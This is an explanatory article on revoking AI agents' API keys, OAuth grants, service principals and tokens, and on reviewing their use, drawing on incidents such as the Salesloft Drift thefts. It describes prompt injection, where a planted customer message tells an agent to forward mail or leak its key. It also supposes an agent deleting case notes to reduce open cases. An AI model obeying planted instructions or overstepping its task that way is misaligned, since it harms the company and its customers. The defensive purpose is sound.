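# Revoking the credentials of AI agents and reviewing what was done with them

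## What credentials an AI agent holds and what revocation means

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by searching a database, sending an email or starting a server. Most of those tools belong to other systems, which use credentials to decide whether to accept a request. A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. Agents use keys and tokens, which are long strings of characters that work for software much as passwords do for people.

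Revocation ends a credential's validity before it would expire. It blocks later requests but cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted record, so a revocation usually calls for a review of how the credential was used. Incidents such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 have made this a practical matter for companies that run agents.

A customer-support agent at a hypothetical company sends its replies through an outside email service using an API key, a long-lived secret string. The support manager has let the agent read and sort her email, and an OAuth grant records that permission. The agent reads order records and writes case notes in the company's cloud storage through a service principal, which is an account for software rather than a person. On busy days, the agent starts helper agents, gives each a single job, such as summarizing one customer's orders, and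 issues each a token that works for 15 minutes.

### How a system authorizes a tool call

Suppose a customer writes to this company to ask where a parcel is. The agent's model reads the message and produces a short structured text that specifies a tool for sending email, a recipient and the reply. This text has no effect outside the model until the surrounding software turns it into a tool call, which here is a request to the email service with the API key attached.

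The request then reaches an enforcement point, the gateway or service that accepts or refuses it. The enforcement point checks whether the credential is genuine, is still valid, applies to this service, and covers the operation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its *Authorization* (2026), a server returns error code 401 for an invalid or expired token and 403 for a request that goes beyond the token's permissions. If the checks succeed, the email service sends the reply. The sent email is an effect, a lasting result of the tool call. Reading an order record changes nothing in storage, but the agent now has the data.

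The same specification requires the agent's software to include the token in every web request, even within a single session. Revocation depends on this repetition because once an enforcement point detects that a credential is no longer valid, it can refuse the next request.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that "the model proposes", meaning that its choice of a tool is an input to a decision the surrounding system must make. But the enforcement point's decision is quite narrow. The paper points out that a permission such as "email.send" does not encode the task or the allowed recipients, so a delivery update to a customer and a copy of the customer list to a stranger can pass the same check.

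### Issuer, scope, expiry and revocation

A credential's issuer creates it, and other systems accept it on the issuer's authority. Its scope is the operations and data it covers. Its expiry is the time when it automatically stops working.

Most of the credentials that agents hold are bearer tokens in the broad sense, meaning that they work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that "any party in possession" of it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key. Much of the appeal is convenience, since a program only has to copy a string into a request, but a thief can use a stolen token just as easily. Jones and Hardt therefore recommend lifetimes of an hour or less, which limit how long a stolen copy is useful. Proof-of-possession tokens require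 the caller to show control of a separate private key, so the token alone is not enough.

*Securing non-human identities*, a post by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley for customers of the internet company Cloudflare, compares the credential to a passport and the policy that sets its permissions to a visa. A valid passport does not admit its holder to every country. Unlike a passport, however, a bearer token has nothing like a photograph to identify its holder.

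In OAuth, the standard by which people let applications act on their accounts, revocation has a fairly exact meaning. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu write in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013) that a revocation request invalidates the token and, where applicable, the grant it came from and other tokens from that grant. They call for the invalidation to be immediate but acknowledge that it may reach some servers later than others.

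Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and revoking the old one. An operator who creates a new API key but leaves the old one valid has only added a key. Deletion is a separate operation. Surapani and colleagues propose separate "suspended" and "retired" states for an agent's identity, partly so that its audit records survive when its access ends. Anyone who later reviews the agent's conduct will need those records.

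### Four kinds of credential

The invented support agent has one of each of the main kinds.

| Kind | Who issues it | How long it usually lives | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service that accepts it, at an account holder's request | Months or years, often until someone revokes it | That the caller has the key |
| OAuth grant | An authorization server, after the account's owner approves | Often until someone revokes it; its access tokens often last about an hour | That the owner allowed this application certain access |
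| Service principal | An organization's identity system | As long as the application; its secrets and certificates may expire sooner | Through those secrets or certificates, which application is asking |
| Temporary token | An identity system, a cloud platform or a program entitled to issue tokens | Minutes to hours | That its issuer allowed limited access for a limited time |

The rows describe different kinds of things. An API key is a string, an OAuth grant is a recorded permission, and a service principal is an account. A grant or a service principal can have several strings issued under it, which is one reason "revoke the agent's credential" is seldom a complete instruction.

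API keys are the simplest credentials, but the email service in the example cannot tell the support agent from any other program with the same key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes a similar problem with passwords that led to OAuth. A person who wanted an outside application to use her account had to give it her password, and she could cut off one application only by changing the password for all of them. With OAuth, she approves the application at an authorization server, which then issues it tokens. The application sends an access token to the service that holds the data. If the server also issues a longer-lived refresh token, the application sends that only to the authorization server, to get new access tokens. The support agent can therefore keep reading the manager's mailbox for months with access tokens that each last an hour.

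A service principal is an account for software in an organization's own directory. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, it represents an application inside one organization and determines what the application can do there. Microsoft has since built a special type for agents. It no longer recommends ordinary service principals for them because, it says, these do not require a human sponsor and do not produce audit entries that identify an agent as such.

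Temporary tokens often come from one of the other three. Microsoft describes how this works in Foundry, its platform for building agents. When an agent calls a tool, the hosting service first proves to Entra ID that it may act for the agent, and receives a token for the agent's identity. It exchanges this token for another meant for a single destination, such as a storage service. The destination validates the second token, looks up the roles the organization has assigned to the agent, and grants or denies access. Microsoft calls a token obtained this way a scoped access token. It is one kind of derived credential, meaning a credential obtained by using another.

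In practice, long-lived credentials are the most common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of these, 88% required credentials. Some 53% relied on fixed API keys or similar personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that suggest a similar pattern inside companies, with 45.6% of organizations running agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treating agents as identities in their own right. Revoking a shared key cuts off every program that uses it, and the service's records may not show which program made a given request.

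### How the agent came by it

The kind of credential determines how to revoke it, but whether anyone knows it needs revoking depends more on how the agent got it.

An operator issues some credentials to the agent on purpose, like the email key in the example. A user delegates others, as the support manager did with her mailbox. In both cases somebody made a decision that normally leaves a record, even if people later forget it. Hutchings and colleagues write that Cloudflare added a page listing connected applications because customers may forget why they granted an application access.

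Agents also inherit credentials from the machine they run on. MCP's authorization rules cover tools that an agent reaches over the web. For tools that run as local programs, developers should, under the specification, take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and secrets already on the computer. Many agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, work the same way. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill that runs locally gets access to environment variables and cloud credential files without anyone approving each credential. Security researchers call this ambient authority. For example, a coding agent on a personal laptop has the user's own access rights. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that such an agent could therefore reach and use the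 user's stored secrets and logins.

An agent may also find a credential in a document, a code repository or a web page. A survey that *Agent Authenticator* cites counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public part of GitHub in 2025. It found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files alone, of which 2,117, or roughly one in eleven, were valid. An agent that tries each string it finds loses little when one doesn't work.

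Finally, an agent can create credentials itself, as the support agent does whenever it issues a 15-minute token to a helper. An agent with enough rights over a cloud account could also create a new API key or service principal. Commercial platforms already let software do this by design. In Microsoft's Entra ID, a service can create more agent identities using the credentials held by an object called an agent identity blueprint.

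Most inventories, the lists in which organizations record their credentials and who is responsible for each, don't link an agent to the credentials it inherited, found or made itself. Organizations add an entry when someone requests or approves a credential, and nobody did either for the agent. An inherited credential may be listed under the employee or server it belongs to, with no note that an agent can read it. For a found credential, the issuer's records list the original holder, who may not know that it leaked, and the agent's first use of it may be the first sign that the agent has it. Credentials that an agent makes can appear and expire between two updates of the inventory. If any trace of them remains, it is in the logs of the system that issued them.

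Credential inventories were already poor before agents arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical credentials of service accounts as long-lived, created by developers, embedded in configuration and never reviewed. It cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that found several dozen machine identities for each human one; Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144. The gap suggests that there is no settled way to count them. Some agents are missing from inventories altogether. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents, and would extend the inventory from credentials to capabilities: which tools an agent can call, which further agents it can create, and who is responsible for it. Such an inventory would record the support agent's power to issue tokens, though perhaps not every token, and would be less useful for tracking keys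 the agent finds later.

### Theft, manipulation and unprompted misuse

Three quite different situations call for revocation, and a new credential is an adequate remedy in only one of them.

A thief may use the agent's credential. For example, if the support agent's email key ends up in a log file, an outsider could copy it and send fraudulent invoices in the company's name, even though the agent has done nothing unusual. The agent can go back to work once the company has rotated the key and made sure the new one won't end up in the same log.

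The agent may also be following instructions planted in text it has read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer's message might contain a paragraph telling any AI system that processes it to forward the manager's recent mail to an outside address. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that information an agent picks up along the way can influence its decisions without granting it any authority. However, the enforcement point still receives a request from the right program with the right token. Rotating the token does little good, because the message is still in the mailbox and the agent may read it again with its new token.

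An agent can also misuse valid access with no attacker involved. If told to reduce the number of open cases, the support agent might discover that its service principal allows it to delete case notes, and delete them. Otsuka and colleagues list milder causes of misuse, such as a hallucinated tool call or a change in behavior between model versions. They make the general point that authentication shows who is making a request, not what that party will do next. A new credential with the same scope would let the agent do the same thing again, so the company has to narrow the permissions, change the agent or stop running it.

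Proof-of-possession tokens would help against the thief, who lacks the private key, but not in the other two cases, where the legitimate holder makes the request. The company may not know at first which case it faces, because the records of the email service or the mailbox may show the same credential in all three. One case can also lead to another. If the paragraph in the customer's message leads the agent to reply with its own API key, the company has both a manipulated agent and a thief to deal with.

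## Revoking API keys and OAuth grants

In the last example, the support agent sent its email key to a stranger. The company can log in to the email service, find the key and delete it, which is how most services revoke an API key. Deletion is quick, but other programs may depend on the same key, and the company may not know which. With an OAuth grant, the account's owner can usually see which application will lose access, but some of its tokens may keep working after she revokes the grant.

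### How deleting an API key works

An API key is usually a random string with no permissions written into it. The service that issues the key stores a record of the account to bill, the allowed operations and any limits. Careful services file this record under a hash of the key, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the key but impractical to reverse. The service hashes the key in each request, looks for a matching record, and allows what the record permits.

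Deleting a key removes its record or marks it inactive. The service then finds no valid record for the key and rejects any request that uses it, although a large service may take some time to update all its servers. The company doesn't need to know who has copies of the key, because all of them stop working. This includes the support agent's own copy, so the agent can't send email until it has a new key.

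### The usual order of rotation

To avoid such interruptions, operators usually create the new key before they delete the old one. Google Cloud advises customers to install the new key everywhere the old one was used before deleting the old one. The new key needs the same restrictions as the old one, or programs that depend on it may fail. The company in the example would create a second email key, put it in the support agent's configuration, check that replies still go out, and then delete the first key.

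The thief can use the old key until the last of these steps. Finding and updating every program may take days, but a thief may need far less time. In August 2025, someone with a stolen OAuth credential copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

Even so, Google Cloud gives this order for credentials that a customer believes were stolen, and warns customers to avoid an outage. The security firm Safeguard gave similar advice after a breach in October 2026, as Poireault reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). It told users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, and to test each old key afterward to confirm that the provider refuses it. The test is useful because it's easy to delete the wrong key from a list of similar names.

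The alternative is to delete the key first and repair whatever breaks. The choice depends on what the thief can do with the key and how much harm an interruption would cause. For the support agent, a few hours of late replies about parcels would probably do less harm than fraudulent invoices in the company's name, so the company should delete the key immediately. The decision is harder for a key that a payment system depends on. Some services let an operator restrict the old key to the company's own network addresses in the meantime, which blocks most thieves without stopping the company's programs.

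If a planted message led the agent to leak the old key, the company should pause the agent and remove the message before giving it a new key.

### Why it is hard to know what will break

An operator can delete a key using its single entry in the issuer's list. Replacing it without an outage is harder because she has to find every program that uses it, and people copy keys freely. Safeguard's list of places to update includes automated build systems, environment files, local agent configurations, production applications and team members' computers.

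Agents can leave copies of a key in places that a search of configuration files will miss. A user may have pasted the key into a conversation, and the agent may have saved it in its memory, the notes it reads in later sessions. A coding agent may also have written the key into a script that someone then copied to another server. After the rotation, an agent with the old key in its notes may keep trying it and report that the email service is down.

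Outside platforms also hold copies of keys. For instance, a company that has given its email key to a scheduling service can see that the connection exists, but it can't search the service's computers or backups. Somebody has to remember the connection and enter the new key there by hand.

Many issuers show when each key was last used, which helps identify keys that nobody needs. But a key idle for two months may belong to a program that runs once a quarter. These records are also weak evidence that a key has not been stolen. Safeguard advised users to revoke potentially exposed keys even if they had found no suspicious use.

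### What issuers now offer

Issuers have started to take over some of this work. Hutchings and colleagues describe how Cloudflare automatically revokes its own API tokens when they appear in public code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. New Cloudflare tokens begin with a recognizable prefix, such as "cfut_" for a user's token, followed by 40 characters and a checksum, a short value calculated from the rest. GitHub scans each change to the code for strings in this format and uses the checksum to rule out lookalikes. When it finds a token, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token and emails the owner.

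This reverses the usual order of rotation, because the old token stops working before the owner has a new one. That seems right for public code, which anyone can read. When a token appears in a private repository, GitHub only notifies the owner, who decides what to do. Tokens in Cloudflare's earlier format still work, but scanners recognize them less reliably, so customers have to replace them to get the full benefit.

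Scanning repositories cannot find a key that a thief took from someone's computer if the key was never in a repository. Criminals collect such keys and other data with malware called infostealers, and release some of it free to advertise paid subscriptions. In *signing in without actually signing in*, researchers at the identity company Okta searched one batch of this data for API keys and session tokens for AI services. The batch contained 5,871 folders and appeared on a Telegram channel on August 2, 2026.

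GitHub also issues credentials, and many coding agents use its tokens to read and change code. In August 2026, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators can limit emergency actions to one type of credential. Previously, these actions applied to all of a user's credentials at once. An administrator can now, for example, delete an employee's personal access tokens, which work much like API keys, and keep the SSH keys she uses to upload code.

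Administrators have two such actions. Revoking SSO authorizations cuts a credential off from organizations that require single sign-on (one company login for many services), but the credential still works for the user's other repositories. Deleting keys and tokens ends the credential completely, but GitHub offers this only to enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts. An enterprise with neither single sign-on nor managed accounts can't use either action, though it can set a policy that makes all personal access tokens expire.

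Neither action reaches three types of credential that matter for agents:

- GitHub App installation tokens, which an app uses to act in its own right wherever an organization has installed it.
- Deploy keys, which give a program access to a single repository. GitHub does delete a deploy key if it deletes the personal access token or OAuth app token that created it, but a deploy key that someone made on the website survives.
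- The GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates for each automated job in its Actions service.

A coding agent that works through an installed app could therefore keep its access after an administrator deletes every employee's tokens. To stop it, the administrator has to suspend or uninstall the app.

Deleting credentials across a whole enterprise also makes an outage hard to avoid. GitHub works through members in batches and may delete credentials they create after the process begins, so it tells administrators to wait until it finishes before creating replacements. GitHub reserves these bulk actions for major incidents because they are likely to break automations, and says restoring the original state could take months of work.

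### Keeping the key in a vault

Rotating a key would be much easier if the agent didn't have it. A vault is a service that stores secrets and controls which programs may use them. Google Cloud recommends using one to store credentials and rotate them regularly. In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software fetches the key from the vault when it starts. An operator can then replace the key with one change in the vault, but the agent still receives a copy, which can end up in a log or in its memory.

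In a stricter arrangement, the agent has only a handle, a name such as "support-email" that is useless outside the company. When the agent wants to send a reply, it passes the message and the handle to a broker, a separate program that the agent cannot change. The broker checks that this agent may use this handle, gets the key from the vault, and sends the email service a request containing the message and the key. The agent receives only the result.

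The company can now rotate the key without changing the agent, because the broker uses the new key from the next request on. It can also cut off one agent by withdrawing that agent's right to use the handle, even if ten other programs use the same key. A planted message can't make the agent reveal a key it never had, but it can still make the agent ask the broker to send a fraudulent email. The account is therefore much less protected than the key unless the broker also checks recipients or contents.

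A vault also attracts attackers because it holds so many keys. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an online service called Console that lets teams share access to AI models. Console stored each team's keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and used them to make requests without showing them to team members. On the night of October 16, 2026, according to Poireault, someone gained access to an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode warned that saved provider keys might have leaked and said 1.4% of Console users were affected.

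Some users found hundreds of dollars in unexpected charges, and a few found over $1,000, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed had leaked. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund customers. Users still had to list every key they had ever stored in Console, revoke each one with its provider, and update any other program that used it. Removing a team member's access to Console would not have helped, because the thief could use the keys directly with the providers. Safeguard recommended giving Console its own restricted key, so that revoking it would not disrupt other programs.

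### From consent to access token

The support agent got its OAuth access to the manager's mailbox in four steps:

1. The agent's software sent the manager's browser to the authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wanted.
2. The manager logged in and approved. The server recorded a grant that links the application, her account and the permissions.
3. The server sent her browser back to the application with a one-time code. The application exchanged this code for an access token and a refresh token, and proved its own identity with a client secret, a sort of password for applications.
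4. The application now reads the mailbox with the access token, and uses the refresh token to replace it whenever it expires.

The manager doesn't take part in the fourth step, and changing her password may not stop it, since the application never used the password.

Attackers can also get a grant of their own. Microsoft describes campaigns that began in mid-2025, in which callers posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a malicious application. In several confirmed cases, the application was disguised as Data Loader, a legitimate tool for Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer and sales records. The attackers didn't need to steal a token, because the server issued tokens to their application in the normal way. An employee who discovers such a trick has to revoke the grant.

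### What survives each revocation

RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al.) is the standard for revoking OAuth tokens. It requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. This difference causes much of the variation between services.

| What someone revokes | Access tokens already issued | Refresh token | What the application can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
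| One access token | That token stops working, if the server supports this | May survive | Get a new access token, if the refresh token survives |
| The refresh token | Should stop working if the server can revoke them; otherwise they last until they expire | Stops working | Use any surviving access token, often for up to an hour |
| The whole grant | Should stop working, but some services may accept them until they expire | Stops working | The same, after which it needs the user's consent again |

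Revoking only the access token is the least useful choice, because the standard allows but doesn't require the server to revoke the refresh token too. If the refresh token stays valid, the application, or a thief who can use that token, can get a new access token in seconds.

How much a single revocation request ends depends on the product. When any one token is revoked, Connect2id's server ends all related tokens and deletes the stored authorization, according to the company's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*. Resend, an email service, tells developers in *Revoke Token* that revoking a refresh token ends the entire grant, but that they cannot revoke an individual access token.

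The cloud printing service ezeep offers no way to revoke an access token, according to its *Token Revocation*. Once the refresh token has been revoked, the application "may not continue to use" an access token that is still valid, but this rule depends on the application's compliance. Someone who has stolen the access token could ignore the rule and keep using the token until it expires, which happens within an hour.

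A user may also have given the same application several grants, perhaps by connecting it more than once. According to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke*, revoking a refresh token ends only the tokens from the same grant. Developers have to revoke tokens from other grants separately, even if the same user approved them all.

An application revokes a token by sending it to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that application. The manager cannot send this request because she does not have the token. Instead, she revokes the grant in her account settings, usually from a list of connected applications.

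The server's answer can also mislead an operator, because the standard has it return code 200, the normal sign of success, even if the token was already invalid or never existed. An operator who pastes in a damaged copy of the token therefore gets the same answer as one who revokes the real token. Code 503 means the server is temporarily unavailable, and the application must assume the token still exists and try again later.

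### Signed tokens and introspection

An access token may keep working after its grant has ended if the service checks it without contacting the authorization server. Some access tokens are random strings that refer to a record at that server, much like an API key. Others are self-contained and include the user's identity, the permissions and the expiry time, followed by a digital signature that the authorization server made with its signing key. The mail service can check the signature with the matching public key and read the rest from the token, so it doesn't need to contact the authorization server.

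A service can check a self-contained token by itself, which is fast and convenient, especially when many services accept the token. But revocation changes only the authorization server's records, not the token's text, signature or expiry time, so a service that checks nothing else will accept a revoked token until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revoking such tokens immediately requires further communication between the authorization server and the service, which their standard does not define. As an alternative, they suggest keeping access tokens short-lived.

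*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, defines how a service can check whether a token is still valid. The mail service sends the token it has received to the authorization server. The server checks that the token's validity period has begun and has not ended, that nobody has revoked the token, that any signature is genuine, and that the token is valid at this service. It then returns a field called "active", set to true or false. For an active token, it may also return details such as the permissions and the application's name.

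The server should give no reason when it answers "false", so that outsiders learn little about its records. The mail service therefore can't tell from the answer whether the token expired or someone revoked it. Anyone who later investigates the agent's refused requests has to look for the reason in the authorization server's logs.

Checking a token with the server on every request takes time and adds to the server's load, so the standard lets services reuse stored answers. Richer acknowledges that a revoked token can still work while a service relies on an old answer, and notes that highly sensitive systems can opt not to store answers.

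Suppose the support agent gets a one-hour access token at 10:00 and the manager revokes the grant at 10:05. A mail service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it until 11:00. A service that checks the token with the authorization server on every request will refuse the next request. If it caches each result for five minutes, it may accept the token until 10:10. An agent or a thief's script could copy a large mailbox in the 55 minutes that the first service allows.

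A service can also combine these methods, because introspection works for self-contained tokens too. For example, it could rely on the signature when an agent reads a single message, but check with the authorization server before letting the agent export or delete a whole mailbox.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies that had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to their customer records. Drift answers visitors' questions on company websites. Many of its customers had approved an OAuth grant that let it use their Salesforce data, so Drift's servers held working tokens for all of these accounts.

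According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens.

Google's security researchers date the thefts of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18 (Larsen, Lin et al., *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers then had to reauthorize Drift to reconnect it.

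The two companies were right to revoke the refresh tokens along with the access tokens, because the attacker might otherwise have used them to get new access tokens. But the revocation came too late for many customers, including Cloudflare. Cloudflare found that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent parts of the next two days studying how the company organized its data. The attacker counted the support cases on August 16, then returned the next day and copied their text between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18. The attacker then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

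Cloudflare saw no further activity by the attacker after August 17. The revocation on August 20 may have prevented the attacker from returning, but it couldn't recover the data. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until August 23, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Cloudflare then disabled the Drift user account and revoked the integration's client ID and secrets.

The stolen text included customers' contact details and their correspondence with Cloudflare's support staff, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into their messages. Cloudflare searched the text for its own API tokens, found 104 and rotated them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker was mainly after such credentials. They observed the attacker searching the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud platform, and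 tokens for the data service Snowflake. Ending Drift's access to Salesforce did not revoke these credentials, which came from other issuers.

The revocation of August 20 also did not cover some of Drift's own credentials. At first, Salesloft believed that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked these tokens, which belonged to separate grants, and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift.

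Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Clari/Salesloft could not revoke those keys, because only the customer or the service that issued a key could. It asked customers to open Drift's settings, list their connections, and replace each key through the provider that issued it. For OAuth connections, it eventually rotated the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. It took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

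Similar thefts followed. Microsoft reports that attackers abused the Salesforce connections of Gainsight, another business software company, in November 2025 and of Klue, a market intelligence platform, in June 2026. Like OpenCode, both companies were intermediaries that held credentials for many customers.

Systems that a company no longer needs are a particular risk because they may still hold valid tokens. In a notice titled *Security Update*, the AI company Context wrote that someone had stolen OAuth tokens from an older product before Context shut down the product's cloud environment. Shutting down such an environment destroys the company's copies of the tokens, but it doesn't end the grants or disable stolen copies. A company should revoke the tokens before deleting them, because a revocation request under RFC 7009 must include the token itself.

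## Disabling service principals and other machine identities

The customer-support agent needs a credential to sign in as its service principal, and the principal may accept several. For example, a developer may have created a client secret while testing the agent. An administrator may later have added a certificate for everyday use, and another team may have set up a trust link so that the company's build system can sign in too. If the client secret turns up in public code, deleting it leaves the certificate and the trust link still working.

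### An identity and its credentials

The agent sends its client secret to the identity system, so anyone who copies the secret can sign in. With a certificate, the agent signs its request with a private key and sends the signature but not the key. A trust link, which Microsoft calls a federated identity credential, makes Entra ID accept tokens from a particular outside system, such as a build system. The link contains no secret, so scanners that search for leaked strings won't find it, but anyone who controls the build system's account can use it to sign in.

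Entra ID can store an application's credentials in two places, the app registration and the service principal. The app registration is the application's master record and belongs to the organization that developed it. Each organization that uses the application has its own service principal for it. Developers usually put credentials on the registration, but Entra ID also accepts them on the service principal unless the organization has blocked this. An administrator who checks only the registration could therefore miss a credential that still works.

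An intruder who adds a credential to a service principal can keep signing in with it after the company recovers its employees' stolen accounts. In May 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion by a group it calls Storm-2949, which had tricked employees into approving password resets and taken over their accounts. The group then tried to add a credential to a service principal, but failed because it lacked the necessary permission.

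The group then took over three more accounts. One victim had owner rights over a Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Within four minutes, the group had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, including database connection strings and identity credentials. It also obtained keys to storage accounts and downloaded data over several days, switching between these keys and ordinary sign-ins as the company's controls changed. Disabling the employees' accounts would not have stopped the storage keys from working.

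The group also tried to read the vault through a virtual machine's managed identity, an account whose credentials Microsoft's Azure cloud platform creates and replaces automatically. Permissions blocked the group a second time, because that identity wasn't allowed to read the secrets.

### What each action stops

An operator who suspects that someone has misused a service principal has four main options in Entra ID.

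| Action | What it stops | What may break | Access tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one secret | New sign-ins with that secret | Programs that use the secret | Normally work until they expire |
| Remove roles | The operations those roles allowed | Any task that needs them | Lose the access only where the service looks up roles on each request |
| Disable the principal | All new sign-ins, with any credential | Every program that signs in as the principal | Microsoft Graph may refuse them early; elsewhere they normally work until they expire |
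| Delete the principal | The same as disabling | The same, and the company may have to rebuild its settings after 30 days | The same as disabling |

Deleting one secret causes the least disruption, but it's enough only if the operator is confident that nobody used the secret to add another credential. Disabling the principal also blocks credentials that the operator doesn't know about. Microsoft recommends disabling a principal for investigations and temporary stops, and deleting it for permanent retirement. The operator can restore a deleted principal within 30 days, but a disabled one is easier to examine and restore during an incident.

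Removing roles lets the agent keep some of its functions. For example, the company could take away the support agent's right to delete case notes but let it continue reading orders. A storage service that looks up the agent's roles on each request will soon apply the change. However, some permissions are part of the token itself, including many for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and directory data. Removing those permissions doesn't change tokens already issued. Someone who has stolen the agent's secret can also still sign in, and will regain the access if the roles are restored.

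Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a feature that can end tokens early when someone disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high-risk. Deleting a single secret is not listed as a trigger. The feature covers requests to Microsoft Graph by an organization's line-of-business applications, but not managed identities or requests to other services.

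Revoking access tokens for risky service principals works only if the application requests a particular capability when it signs in, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). A thief who signs in with a stolen secret can use his own program and has little reason to request that capability. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that a post on Microsoft's community site in August 2026 called the feature "instant revocation".

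Operators should test continuous access evaluation before relying on it. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes deleting the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out Graph requests. A token issued before the deletion kept working for almost another day. The author first suspected a licensing problem, but Graph Explorer may also be outside the feature's scope because it isn't a line-of-business application. The result is therefore only weak evidence about a company's own agents.

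### Google service accounts and AWS roles

Google's equivalent of a service principal is a service account, which can also have several keys. Google Cloud gives the same order of steps for replacing a leaked service account key as for replacing an API key. Deleting the old key stops new sign-ins with it but doesn't end short-lived tokens that someone has already obtained. To cut those off, the operator has to disable the service account, which also stops every other program that runs under it.

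A list of a Google service account's keys doesn't show every program or user that can act as the account. A program can do so without a key if it runs on a Google server that has the account attached, and so can a user who has permission to impersonate the account.

On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, agents often work through roles. A role has permissions but no password or permanent key that an operator could delete. Its trust policy determines which programs can assume the role and receive temporary credentials for a session. Because AWS checks permissions on each request, an operator can add a rule that denies every request from sessions that began before a chosen time. Legitimate programs lose their sessions too, but they can start new ones.

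After the operator ends a session, a thief who can still assume the role can start a new one. The operator therefore also has to tighten the role's trust policy or revoke the credential the thief used to assume the role. If the agent itself is misusing its access, it will start another session too, so the operator has to reduce the role's permissions or stop the agent.

### Entra Agent ID and its blueprints

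Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents, separates identities from credentials more strictly. Each agent has its own identity, which holds its permissions, while the credentials are on a shared blueprint. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part analysis from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, explains how this works. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. When an agent needs access, its software signs in with the blueprint's credential, names the agent, and exchanges the resulting token for one for that agent.

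Nobody can add a credential directly to an individual agent, so an intruder has one less place to hide a credential. But anyone with the blueprint's credential can get tokens for all of its agents.

This makes it hard to choose what to disable. A company might run 40 agents from one blueprint and find in its logs that someone has misused the support agent's identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable that agent alone, which prevents it from getting new tokens. This is sensible if the agent followed a planted instruction. But if a thief has the blueprint's secret, the thief can still get tokens for the other 39 agents. Disabling the blueprint blocks the thief from all 40, but it also stops 39 agents that may not have been misused.

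The company could instead give the blueprint a new credential and delete the stolen one, which would keep the agents running. To do this safely, it needs to know which credential the thief has and whether he has added any others. If it doesn't know, disabling the blueprint for a few hours may be better, especially if some of the agents can access customer data. If low-risk and high-risk agents had separate blueprints, disabling one would interrupt fewer agents.

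Even after an administrator removes every permission shown for an agent, it could still have some access. Agents can inherit permissions from their blueprint, and Datadog Security Labs notes that these don't appear on the agents that inherit them. The blueprint's local account, called a blueprint principal, also has the right to create agents. According to Microsoft, administrators cannot revoke this right, so they have to disable the principal or remove it from the tenant.

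A blueprint can also serve several organizations. Datadog Security Labs staged an attack in which an intruder controlled an administrator's account at a parent company and added a secret to a blueprint there. The blueprint had no agents at the parent company, but a subsidiary had used it to create one that helped employees regain access to their accounts. The new secret also worked in the subsidiary's tenant. The intruder used the agent's permissions to take over an account with full administrative rights over the subsidiary.

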